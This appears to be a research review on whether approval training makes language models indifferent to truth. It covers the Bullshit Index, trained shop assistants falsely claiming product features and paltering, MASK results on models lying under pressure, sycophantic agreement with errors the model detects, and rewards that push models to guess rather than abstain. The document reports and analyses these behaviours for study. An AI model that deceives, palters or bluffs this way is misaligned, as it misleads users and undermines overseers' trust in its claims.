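Liang and colleagues give the most useful answer to the question of agency. Bergstrom and Ogbunu look to the designers, but Liang and colleagues look at the model's "effective belief" (how it internally represents reality) and "effective intent" (which outcomes it prioritises). *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a similar but more general position, that it can be reasonable to attribute beliefs and desires to language models in a modest sense, while attributing consciousness to them calls for more caution.

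Liang and colleagues also say that AI systems can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, which is a stronger claim than they need to make. That sense includes pretence, and a weak correlation between a model's beliefs and its claims doesn't show that the model is pretending.

For a model to resemble Frankfurt's bullshitter, its claims should depend weakly on what it believes and strongly on what earns approval. A weak correlation between claims and beliefs isn't quite enough on its own. A stopped clock shows the same time whatever the real time is, but it isn't bullshitting, because what it shows doesn't depend on its audience either. Similarly, if approval training merely made a model's answers more random, it would damage the model without making it a bullshitter.

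Even before approval training, a model that has only learned to predict text is in a sense indifferent to truth, because it will continue a horoscope as readily as a chemistry textbook. Many of the people who wrote its training data also knew little about their subject and didn't expect anyone to check, and the model may reproduce their bullshit. Approval training is responsible only for whatever indifference it adds, so the right comparison is between the same model before and after that training.

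Language models' claims do seem to have some connection to the truth that approval training could weaken. In a simulated shop, Liang and colleagues found that a model's claims followed the facts it had about the products fairly closely before approval training. That would be surprising if next-word prediction had already made the model completely indifferent to truth.

### Where the comparison with people is loose

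The students in Petrocelli's experiment reacted to a professor they expected to read their work. They hadn't spent years learning to please that professor, and they presumably cared as much about evidence the next day as they had before. Approval training is more like spending ten years in a sales job than facing an audience. The judge's verdict comes after the answer and changes the model itself, so the resulting habits persist in conversations that no judge will ever see.

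So the conditions that lead people to bullshit need restating for language models. The third condition, a person's expectation that nobody will check, becomes a training history in which checks on similar answers were rare or unreliable, whatever the model may now represent about its audience. If that history is what matters, telling a trained chatbot that an expert will review its answer may have little effect, unless its training connected such warnings with stricter judging.

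When Liang and colleagues told models to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's, the models produced more bullshit without any further training. It's hard to say whether they were reacting somewhat as a person does to pressure or imitating how salespeople write.

Some influences on people have no obvious equivalent in a model, such as embarrassment at having nothing to say or tiredness that may keep accountability from working.

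Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can estimate a model's beliefs separately from its claims and don't have to rely on self-reports, as Petrocelli did. But these estimates often come from the probabilities a model gives to multiple-choice answers, and approval training could change those too. If a model learned to favour the pleasing option both in its claims and in these probabilities, the two would still match, and researchers could mistake indifference to truth for sincere error.

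### What the comparison predicts

If approval training recreates the conditions that lead people to bullshit, it should have the following effects:

1. **Claims detach from beliefs.** After approval training, a model's claims should depend less on its beliefs than they did before, and more on what judges like. If its beliefs simply get worse and its claims follow them, the training has caused error rather than indifference.
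2. **The effect is larger where knowledge is missing.** A model that knows the answer can often please the judge by giving it. One that doesn't know has to choose between a guess and an admission of ignorance. If the detachment were just as large on questions the model could easily answer, ignorance would matter less for models than it seems to for people.
3. **Paying for abstention reduces it.** DeVilling recommends rewarding "I don't know" when a model's confidence is low. The extra abstentions should then fall mainly on questions where the model is likely to be wrong. A model that abstains at random has only found another way to earn the reward.
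4. **Reliable checking reduces it.** If false claims regularly lose reward, claims should move back towards beliefs, at least on the kinds of question that the checker covers. If they don't, the cause probably lies somewhere other than in what judges fail to notice.
5. **Checking by a judge with known views does not.** When a model can tell what the judge thinks, its claims should move towards the judge's opinion, even if the judge reads every answer carefully. If close attention from an opinionated judge worked as well as a reliable check, the parallel with people who conform to their audience would fail.

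## Does approval training separate what a model says from what it believes?

The shop experiment by Liang and colleagues is the most direct test of whether approval training separates a model's claims from its beliefs, because they measured both in the same models before and after training.

### A shop assistant that learns to say yes

The simulated shop has 1,200 scenarios. In each, a customer who can see only the prices chooses among three products, such as televisions or microwave ovens, and asks for one feature in particular. A language model plays the sales assistant and has a table, sometimes with gaps, of eight features for each product.

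Liang and colleagues varied what the table showed about that feature for the cheapest product. The table listed the feature as present in the positive condition, absent in the negative condition, and "not specified" in the unknown condition. They chose the cheapest product because a customer is happiest to find the right feature at the lowest price, so a false "yes" about that product would please the customer most.

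The assistants were two small Meta models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, each tested before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. A second language model read each reply and recorded whether the assistant said the product had the feature, lacked it, or might have it. The table gives the share of replies in which the assistant said the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table showed | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
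|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

One customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. The table listed the button for the ovens at $471 and $566, but had no information about it for the cheapest, at $377. Before training, Llama-3-8b correctly said that the two more expensive ovens had the button and that the third was unclear. It also called the $566 oven the cheaper of the two, which looks like an honest error. After training, it said that all three ovens had the button and recommended the cheapest.

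Comparing odds, Liang and colleagues report that training had a larger effect when the feature was unknown than when it was absent. That would fit the prediction that models, like people, bullshit more where they lack knowledge, but the support is weak because it depends on the measure. For Llama-3-8b, false claims rose by 64 percentage points when the feature was unknown and by 56 when it was absent. As a multiple, though, the increase was larger when the feature was absent, nearly sixfold compared with about fourfold. The assistant also had an easier task than a model that vaguely remembers a historical date, because its table marked the unknown feature "not specified" and it could simply repeat that.

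The models' replies were already polite and conversational before the experiment, so Meta had probably given them some approval training. If so, the experiment measures the effect of additional training aimed narrowly at pleasing shoppers, and the effect on an ordinary chatbot could be much smaller. The experiment also lacks a comparison group that got the same amount of training with a different reward. However, Liang and colleagues say that misalignment fell drastically in related work where judges saw a simulated outcome before giving feedback, which suggests that the reward caused the effect, not the extra training.

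### How the Bullshit Index works

To check whether training had damaged the models' beliefs, Liang and colleagues also asked each model directly whether the product had the feature, with 1 for yes and 2 for no. They measured the model's belief, p, as the probability it gave to "yes" as the first token (a word or part of one) of its answer. They compared p with the model's claim to the customer, y, which is 1 if the model claimed the statement was true and 0 if it claimed the statement was false.

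BI = 1 − |r|

r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claimed were true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it claimed were false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claimed were true. The result, r, is an ordinary correlation in which one variable has only two values.

Suppose a model's beliefs in six statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and it claims the first three are true. Then μ₁ is 0.8, μ₀ is 0.2, σ is about 0.311 and q is 0.5. The correlation is 0.965, so the index is 0.035, close to the minimum. If the same model claims the first five are true, μ₁ falls to 0.58, μ₀ falls to 0.1 and q rises to 5/6. The correlation drops to 0.575 and the index rises to 0.42.

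Liang and colleagues report that the index in the shop rose from 0.379 before training to 0.665 after it (95% confidence interval for the increase, 0.216 to 0.355). Positive claims became more common, especially where the model's belief in them was low. The researchers conclude that the model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

The index is undefined for a model that says "yes" to everything, because the model never claims that a statement is false and so μ₀ doesn't exist. This is awkward for a measure of indifference, since such a model is about as indifferent as a speaker can be. A consistent liar gets a low score. If the model in the example claimed that only the last three statements were true, the index would again be 0.035, and only the sign of the correlation would show that the model was lying. Frankfurt's distinction requires liars to score low,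 but this means that a low score doesn't prove a model is honest.

A more serious problem is that eagerness to please can look like indifference. In the second version of the example, the model claims that a statement is true whenever it thinks this at least 20% likely. Its claims depend completely on its beliefs, but it has a very low bar for saying "yes". A model with the same beliefs that claims the statements it rates at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 are true is ignoring its beliefs, and it scores 0.89. A rise in the index doesn't show how much is due to a lower bar and how much to ignoring beliefs.

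Psychologists use a measure called d′ for how well someone's answers distinguish two cases, regardless of that person's general tendency to say "yes". A score of zero means that the answers don't distinguish them at all. In the shop results, d′ for products that have the feature versus products that lack it falls after training from 2.3 to 1.5 for Llama-3-8b and from 1.6 to just over 1 for Llama-2-7b. This is a rough estimate that Liang and colleagues don't make, and it uses the facts in the table instead of the models' beliefs. But it suggests that training made both models much more inclined to say "yes" in general, and also reduced how well their answers distinguish the two cases by about a third.

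In the shop, "yes" was also the pleasing answer every time, so a model that had learned to please would behave just like one that had learned to say "yes". Asking about features customers don't want, such as nuts in a snack, would distinguish the two models, because the pleasing answer would then be "no".

### Misleading customers with true statements

Liang and colleagues also had a judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, look for four kinds of bullshit in the replies: paltering, unverified claims (confident statements without evidence), empty rhetoric (fluent language without substance), and weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "some studies suggest").

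The training raised satisfaction as intended, with more than 80% of replies getting the top rating afterwards, a 48% increase. But paltering also rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. These increases are apparently in percentage points.

In one scenario, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The product table listed two models with one, the cheaper at $302, and a third model at $268 with no filter specified. Before training, the assistant recommended the $302 model. After training, it recommended the $268 model as the cheapest "that may meet your requirement", praised it for being bagless, and pointed out that a corded machine can't run out of battery. It didn't mention that the filter was unspecified or that the machine was heavy and noisy.

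The researchers estimated harm with a regression relating the four kinds of bullshit to how well customers' decisions turned out. The coefficient for paltering went from −0.49 before training to −0.89 after it, which made it the most harmful of the four. Unverified claims stayed about as harmful (−0.58 before, −0.53 after), and weasel words went from slightly harmful to harmless. But the regression doesn't adjust for which products were available. An assistant has more reason to palter when the truth is disappointing, so some of the harm attributed to paltering may come from poor products.

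It's also debatable whether more paltering means more indifference. The trained assistant may have used its table skilfully to choose what to leave out, or it may have learned to list attractive features of the cheapest option regardless of whether the customer's question has a good answer. The judge model's ratings can't distinguish these cases because they record only that something important is missing.

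People don't agree much about these categories either. Liang and colleagues asked 1,200 participants to rate replies from 30 scenarios, with ten people for each combination of scenario and category. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The judge model matched the majority 70% to 90% of the time, and always matched it when at least 80% of raters agreed. In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's reasoning and mostly endorsed it, but the researchers admit that seeing it first probably influenced them.

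This weakens the results on rhetoric much more than those on product features. It is fairly easy to tell whether an assistant said that an oven has a quick-start button, and the table shows whether that was true.

The effects were smaller outside shopping conversations. The same researchers built BullshitEval, a test with 2,400 scenarios in which a model plays one of 100 advisers, such as someone selling a car whose engine misfires. Each adviser gets four versions of the background facts and six kinds of question, including a leading one that invites agreement. After RLHF, the four kinds of bullshit rose by 7.9 to 9.9 points on this test and by 4.1 to 9.8 points on a set of political questions. Behavior learned from shopping conversations may well carry over only partly to other settings.

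In BullshitEval, prompts also changed models' behavior without further training. Asking models to reason step by step before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering, by about 21 points and 12 to 15 points respectively for GPT-4o-mini (the paper's text and graph differ slightly). Other effects varied, with unverified claims rising by 16 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but falling for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Longer reasoning doesn't automatically help, perhaps because a model can use the extra steps to develop a better sales pitch. Telling models to serve a company as well as the user had its largest effect on unverified claims, which rose by 26 or 27 points for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

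Neither prompt significantly changed the Bullshit Index, which was already 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. These scores are poor evidence about either model, although an index this close to 1 is meant to indicate almost complete indifference to truth. The researchers used only scenarios with a known drawback and counted whether the assistant disclosed it. Because the prompt had already told the model about the drawback, its belief was presumably near 1 nearly every time, and a belief that hardly varies can't correlate with anything. The printed correlations also look ten times too large for the index values beside them.

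### Honesty under pressure

The shop models were small, and already old when the study appeared in 2025. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested 30 widely used models, including the leading ones of the time. To find out what a model believed, they first asked it a neutral factual question three times, and added two related questions for yes-or-no matters. They then gave the model a reason to misstate the same fact, such as a request to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. If the model's statement contradicted its earlier consistent answer, they counted it as a lie.

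Grok 2 lied in 63% of the benchmark's 1,500 examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time, since many replies evaded the question. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60).

Ren and colleagues also followed GPT-4o's replies with a question meant to take it out of its role, asking in effect whether it had told the truth. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of cases. This fits the idea that a model can believe one thing while saying another, and makes the lies harder to dismiss as confusion.

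MASK is only indirect evidence about approval training, though. Ren and colleagues compared finished models with each other, not with their own earlier versions, so the lies could have other causes. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of MASK prompt, including requests to generate disinformation and to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. Some of these prompts amount to orders, and a model that complies may just be obedient. MASK also doesn't count a model as lying when it has no consistent belief, which is reasonable for a test of lying but excludes the questions where we would most expect bullshit.

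*BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models will try to prove false theorems, and they often do. To check whether a model might sincerely believe the false theorem, the researchers asked one of the weaker models, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite. It tried to do so in 97.7% of cases, and the few exceptions came from misreading the problem. The model would argue for either side, depending on what the user wanted. Attempting a proof isn't quite the same as claiming that a theorem is true, but attempting whichever proof the user requests is close to the indifference to truth that Frankfurt described.

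### Confidence before and after training

Other researchers have compared models before and after training by looking at calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) put each question 50 times to models with up to 72 billion parameters. They grouped answers that meant the same thing and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many versions with further training were overconfident.

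Their explanation is that training on text penalizes overconfidence. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 70% of the probability, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would improve its predictions, so training will tend to make that change if the model can learn it easily. Rewards for preferred answers and rewards from a checker both lack this correction. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) is about when training with a checker's reward teaches a model to bluff.

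The most relevant comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The original and a version trained on sample exchanges were both fairly well calibrated. Calibration was much worse in the third version, which was trained on sample exchanges and also with direct preference optimization, a form of approval training. This comparison isolates the effect of approval training better than most studies do, but it covers only one small model.

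The overall pattern holds for somewhat larger models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that, on a difficult multiple-choice test, the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 rose from 0.04 before instruction tuning to 0.48 after it. Accuracy barely changed, from 49.4% to 47.8%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also finds that instruction tuning worsens calibration, by about 13 points on average across six models, and that formatting a question as a chat adds nearly 3 more.

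"Instruction tuning" covers everything developers do to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and approval training is only part of it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests whether models can produce random answers in proportions they can state correctly. Tuned models did worse than their untuned versions in all three families tested. One of the tuned models was a later version of Mistral-7B, whose developers describe no RLHF. So learning from sample exchanges can also distort a model's probabilities.

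These distortions affect the Bullshit Index because it uses a model's probabilities to measure its beliefs. The model that claimed five of its six statements were true had an index of 0.42. If training pushed its beliefs to the extremes, so that 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 all became 1 and the rest became 0, its index would rise to 0.55, even though its claims stayed the same and its beliefs still favoured the same three statements. For a model that claimed only the first three were true, the same change would lower the index from 0.035 to 0. Overconfidence could therefore explain some of the increase that Liang and colleagues found, but it can't explain the false claims, which don't depend on any estimate of belief.

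Calibration can't show whether training changes a model's beliefs or only its claims, because researchers measure both from the model's answers. They have to examine the model's internals to tell which changed.

### Agreeing with an error the model has detected

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, or probe, to find patterns in them, such as one that separates true statements from false ones. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that this pattern is highly similar in models before and after post-training (all the training that follows text prediction). If post-training had changed what models represent as true, the pattern would probably have shifted more.

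In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied how models respond when a user asserts something false, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that agrees might have missed the error, or it might have detected the error and agreed anyway. Pandey examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in twelve models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, many of the heads that responded most strongly to a user's error were also among those that responded most strongly to a false statement on its own. The typical overlap was 67%.

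Pandey then switched these heads off in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The rate at which it agreed with users' errors rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads seem to help the model avoid deferring to users, but it can still tell true from false about as well without them.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because Pandey intervened and the behaviour changed. However, in the 70-billion-parameter models, the heads could influence agreement but weren't uniquely necessary for it, so the mechanism is probably more spread out. The tests also covered only single exchanges with openly available models. Having a signal that distinguishes false statements doesn't amount to knowing that they are false, and Pandey doesn't claim it does.

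A model's beliefs may also shift while it reasons. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) shows that, in models that reason at length before answering, probes can estimate after each sentence how strongly the model leans towards a user's wrong answer. A model could begin with the right answer and reason its way to the wrong one, much as some of Tetlock's participants may have persuaded themselves before meeting their audience. In that case, whether its final answer contradicts its belief depends on when researchers measure the belief.

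The gap between what a model knows and what it says starts before approval training. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, picked out questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly, then reworded the prompts in harmless ways. The reworded prompts produced confident wrong answers at rates of 9% to 43%, in models with only text training as well as in tuned ones. Some of the gap must therefore come from imitating text, or from how the prompt brings out the knowledge.

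The effect of approval training depends heavily on which answers it rewards. Pandey compared Mistral-7B with Zephyr, a chatbot that other developers had built from it using direct preference optimization. Zephyr was 3.6 times as sycophantic, although the importance of the attention heads that detect errors had hardly changed. Pandey then applied the same method to two models with preference pairs designed to discourage sycophancy, and agreement with errors fell from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other. Meta's update of Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3, which changed only the post-training, reduced such agreement from 39% to 3.5%. The internal error signal survived in these cases too. Preference training can evidently teach a model either to use that signal or to override it.

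## Does training press models to answer when they do not know?

Approval training isn't the only possible reason models answer when they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace confident errors to two other causes, the statistics of next-word prediction and tests that mark every answer right or wrong. Neither cause depends on a rater liking the answer. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, compare language models to students who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones because a blank answer gets no points.

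People bullshit more when they feel obliged to answer. If tests alone can create similar pressure on a model, a developer could remove every human judge from training and still get a model that bluffs.

### Errors from predicting text

Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

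Their explanation starts from a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any text predictor can do this if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also produce errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid responses / wrong responses) − δ

A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration that next-word prediction tends to keep small. If a model misclassifies 40% of statements about birthdays, at least 79% minus δ of the birthdays it produces will be wrong.

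No model can tell whether a birthday it has never seen is correct, because birthdays follow no pattern. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how many are missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often. The minimum error rate for birthdays holds even if the training text contains no mistakes and many examples of people saying "I don't know".

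This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A model that always said "I don't know" would never make an error, though it would predict text badly. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, stresses that models can abstain when they are uncertain. So the theorem explains why a raw text predictor makes things up, but not why a finished chatbot still does after developers have had the chance to teach it to abstain.

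### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a model is 30% confident in its best answer. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing would still be better at 1% confidence, so abstaining is never the best response on such a test.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2), and a guess with a 0.3 chance of being right earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average. An answer with a probability p of being right earns an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

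| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1 point (t = 0.5) | 3 points (t = 0.75) | 9 points (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalizing errors is an old idea, used in exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add the proposal that the question itself state t, which they call a confidence target. The right value depends on the use, since a wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry. Without a stated target, a model can't match its caution to the use, and no single model will be best for every purpose.

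Few of the tests that developers compete on penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten benchmarks they examined from popular leaderboards gave no credit for "I don't know".

Their clearest example compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini is more accurate, but if each wrong answer lost one point, it would average −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini would average −0.05. A model that always abstained would score higher than both, at 0.

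When the researchers told GPT-5-mini in an added sentence that only right answers would earn credit, it abstained on just 1.5% of questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. Its earlier abstentions therefore don't mean that it could answer fewer questions correctly than o4-mini.

The model seems to have been fairly good at choosing which questions not to answer. When it was free to abstain, 43% of its answers were right. When it guessed instead, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only 6 points, so roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right. This is only a rough calculation, because the added sentence may have changed other answers too.

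Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested whether stating the penalty would change which methods look worthwhile. They gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard that has the model answer twice and abstains if the two answers disagree.

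Without a stated scoring rule, the safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who cared about accuracy would leave it out. When the rule was included in the question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. The improvement at a penalty of zero is less interesting, because there the researchers had the safeguard pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

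Stating the rule made the models more cautious, but not cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues assert, but don't test, that leaderboards lead developers to choose data and methods that raise their scores. This weakens their argument, because a leaderboard can affect a model only through its developers. Their own example shows that developers can resist this pressure, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy. The argument would be stronger if right-or-wrong grading had the predicted effect when developers used it as the training reward.

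### Training on right-or-wrong rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment in *TruthRL*. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on factual questions using GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In one version, a right answer earned 1 point and any other response, including "I don't know", earned −1.

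Suppose the model tries a question four times, abstaining once and giving three wrong answers. All four responses earn −1, so the model learns nothing from them. If one of the answers is right instead, training reinforces it and discourages the abstention as much as the wrong answers. Only an attempted answer can therefore score above the average of the four.

Training with this reward quickly reduced abstention to almost zero. The table shows averages over four sets of questions, which the models had to answer from memory. Responses not counted as right or wrong are abstentions.

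| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 21.8% | 62.5% | 15.7% |
| Reward with a neutral score for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

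The right-or-wrong reward raised both models' accuracy by about 5 or 6 percentage points, but it also raised their errors by 9 or 10 points, because they stopped abstaining and guessed instead. Training the models to imitate correct answers removed abstention just as completely, so the effect isn't specific to reinforcement learning. Any training that shows a model only the benefits of answering may do the same.

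This is good evidence that the pressure Kalai and colleagues describe can change a model. The reward came from a checker that compared answers with the truth, not from approval, and such checking is supposed to cure indifference.

### Do judges add to the pressure?

Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model would answer, but doesn't fully explain why the answer would sound sure. A program that checks only for the right year gives "probably 1874" the same credit as "1874". If models learn to drop the "probably", it may be because they are imitating confident writers or because judges prefer confident answers.

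WildBench, a benchmark in the survey by Kalai and colleagues, shows how judges could have this effect. It uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could easily get a 3, and a helpful-looking fabrication a 6. In that case, a developer who used these instructions to produce a training reward would reward the fabrication more than the admission of ignorance.

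*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues more generally that if a reward favours length and confidence over accuracy, training will shift a model towards detailed fabrications. That is true, but the paper doesn't measure how often real rewards meet this condition.

The RLHF results in the table don't support a strong version of the claim. RLHF left Qwen's abstention rate unchanged and raised Llama's by almost 7 points. When the models had retrieved documents to work from, RLHF lowered abstention in both, but by less than 3 points. RLHF also made Llama much less accurate without documents, but it didn't cause anything like the collapse in abstention that the checker's reward did.

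How approval training affects abstention must depend on which kind of judge developers use and what they tell the judge to look for, since one judge might mark down "probably 1874" as unhelpful and another might value its candour. Kalai and colleagues point out that RLHF has reduced some hallucinations, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. So the evidence that right-or-wrong rewards suppress abstention is much stronger than the evidence that approval does.

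### How often models make things up

Wherever the pressure comes from, trained models still answer too readily. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 openly available models 270 programming requests that no code could satisfy. Some asked for an algorithm that would violate a theorem, and others for a software package that nobody had published. The models invented something in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. Two-thirds of the inventions had no caveat.

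One request mentioned a deadline and asked for help with a package called dotenv-vault-lite. The package doesn't exist, but 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip. Such answers are harmful because an attacker can register a package under the invented name and wait for people to install it.

The researchers also included 91 similar requests that the models could satisfy, to catch any model that refused everything. Only one of the 1,547 responses to these requests was a wrongful refusal, so the models were far from overcautious.

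Size helped more with some requests than others. Between the smallest and largest models, the rate of invented answers fell from 84% to 32% for theoretical impossibilities, but only from 88% to 61% for packages and features that don't exist. This roughly fits Kalai and colleagues' theory, since a model can learn why an algorithm is impossible, but the names of real packages are arbitrary facts, like birthdays. Dasu and colleagues compared finished models, however, so they can't show which stage of training was responsible.

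Hallucination rates also differ widely between companies' models. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on a factual test called AA-Omniscience. These figures are second-hand, and the 86% can't be a share of all questions, because the site also lists GPT-5.5 as getting 57% of them right. The site's ratio of wrong to right answers appears to treat it as one anyway. All three models now have successors.

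### Paying for "I don't know"

If guessing is a response to the reward, changing the reward should reduce it. Wei and colleagues' main proposal gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 50%. In the earlier example, the abstention now earns 0 while the three wrong answers earn −1, so training makes abstaining on that question more likely. If the model's other attempts are right, the abstention scores below them and becomes less likely.

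After this training, errors fell from 53.1% to 20.5% for Llama and from 61.4% to 12.9% for Qwen. Abstaining at random would also reduce errors, but it would not tend to raise the share of answers that were correct. That share rose from 38% to 60% for Llama and from 27% to 59% for Qwen. The models must have abstained mainly on questions they would have got wrong, as we would expect from the comparison with bullshitting.

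Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reward accurate confidence more directly in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They replace the right-or-wrong reward with a proper scoring rule. Like the Brier score for forecasters, this rule favours reporting one's real confidence. The model learns to estimate the probability that its answer is right, and to abstain when this falls below a threshold the user sets.

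A related method called RLCR shows how such a reward works. The model states a confidence, q, along with its answer, and earns

correct − (correct − q)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a 30% chance of being right, the model earns 0.09 on average by stating 30% and loses 0.27 by stating 90%. Bluffing about its confidence costs it reward, even though it still gives an answer.

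### When the reward for abstaining backfires

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewarding abstention can teach a model to abstain on every problem. The training gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a value c in between for abstaining. A small Qwen model trained by a standard method with c at 0.4 learned to always abstain, although in theory it should have learned to answer whenever its chance of being right was above c.

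The researchers studied the same failure in a maze, where an agent could try to reach a goal or retreat to a safe square nearby. With c at 0.1, the agent stopped retreating. At 0.2 it had some success but soon stopped improving, and at 0.3 or above it always retreated. Only a narrow range of rewards produced useful behaviour, and a developer would have to find that range again for each model and task.

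The trouble is that a model that nearly always abstains hardly ever tries, and so hardly ever gets the reward for succeeding. Arora and colleagues fix this by maximising a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

The logarithm penalises a model heavily when its chance of success is tiny. For example, suppose a simplified model abstains 98% of the time, succeeds 1% and fails 1%, with c at 0.4. The slope that pushes it towards success is about 0.006 under the ordinary reward and about 0.59 under the new formula, roughly a hundred times as steep.

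However, the formula keeps a model from giving up by rewarding some of its guesses. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones, and trains with c set to 0.75. It should always abstain, but it would maximise the new quantity by answering about 36% of the time.

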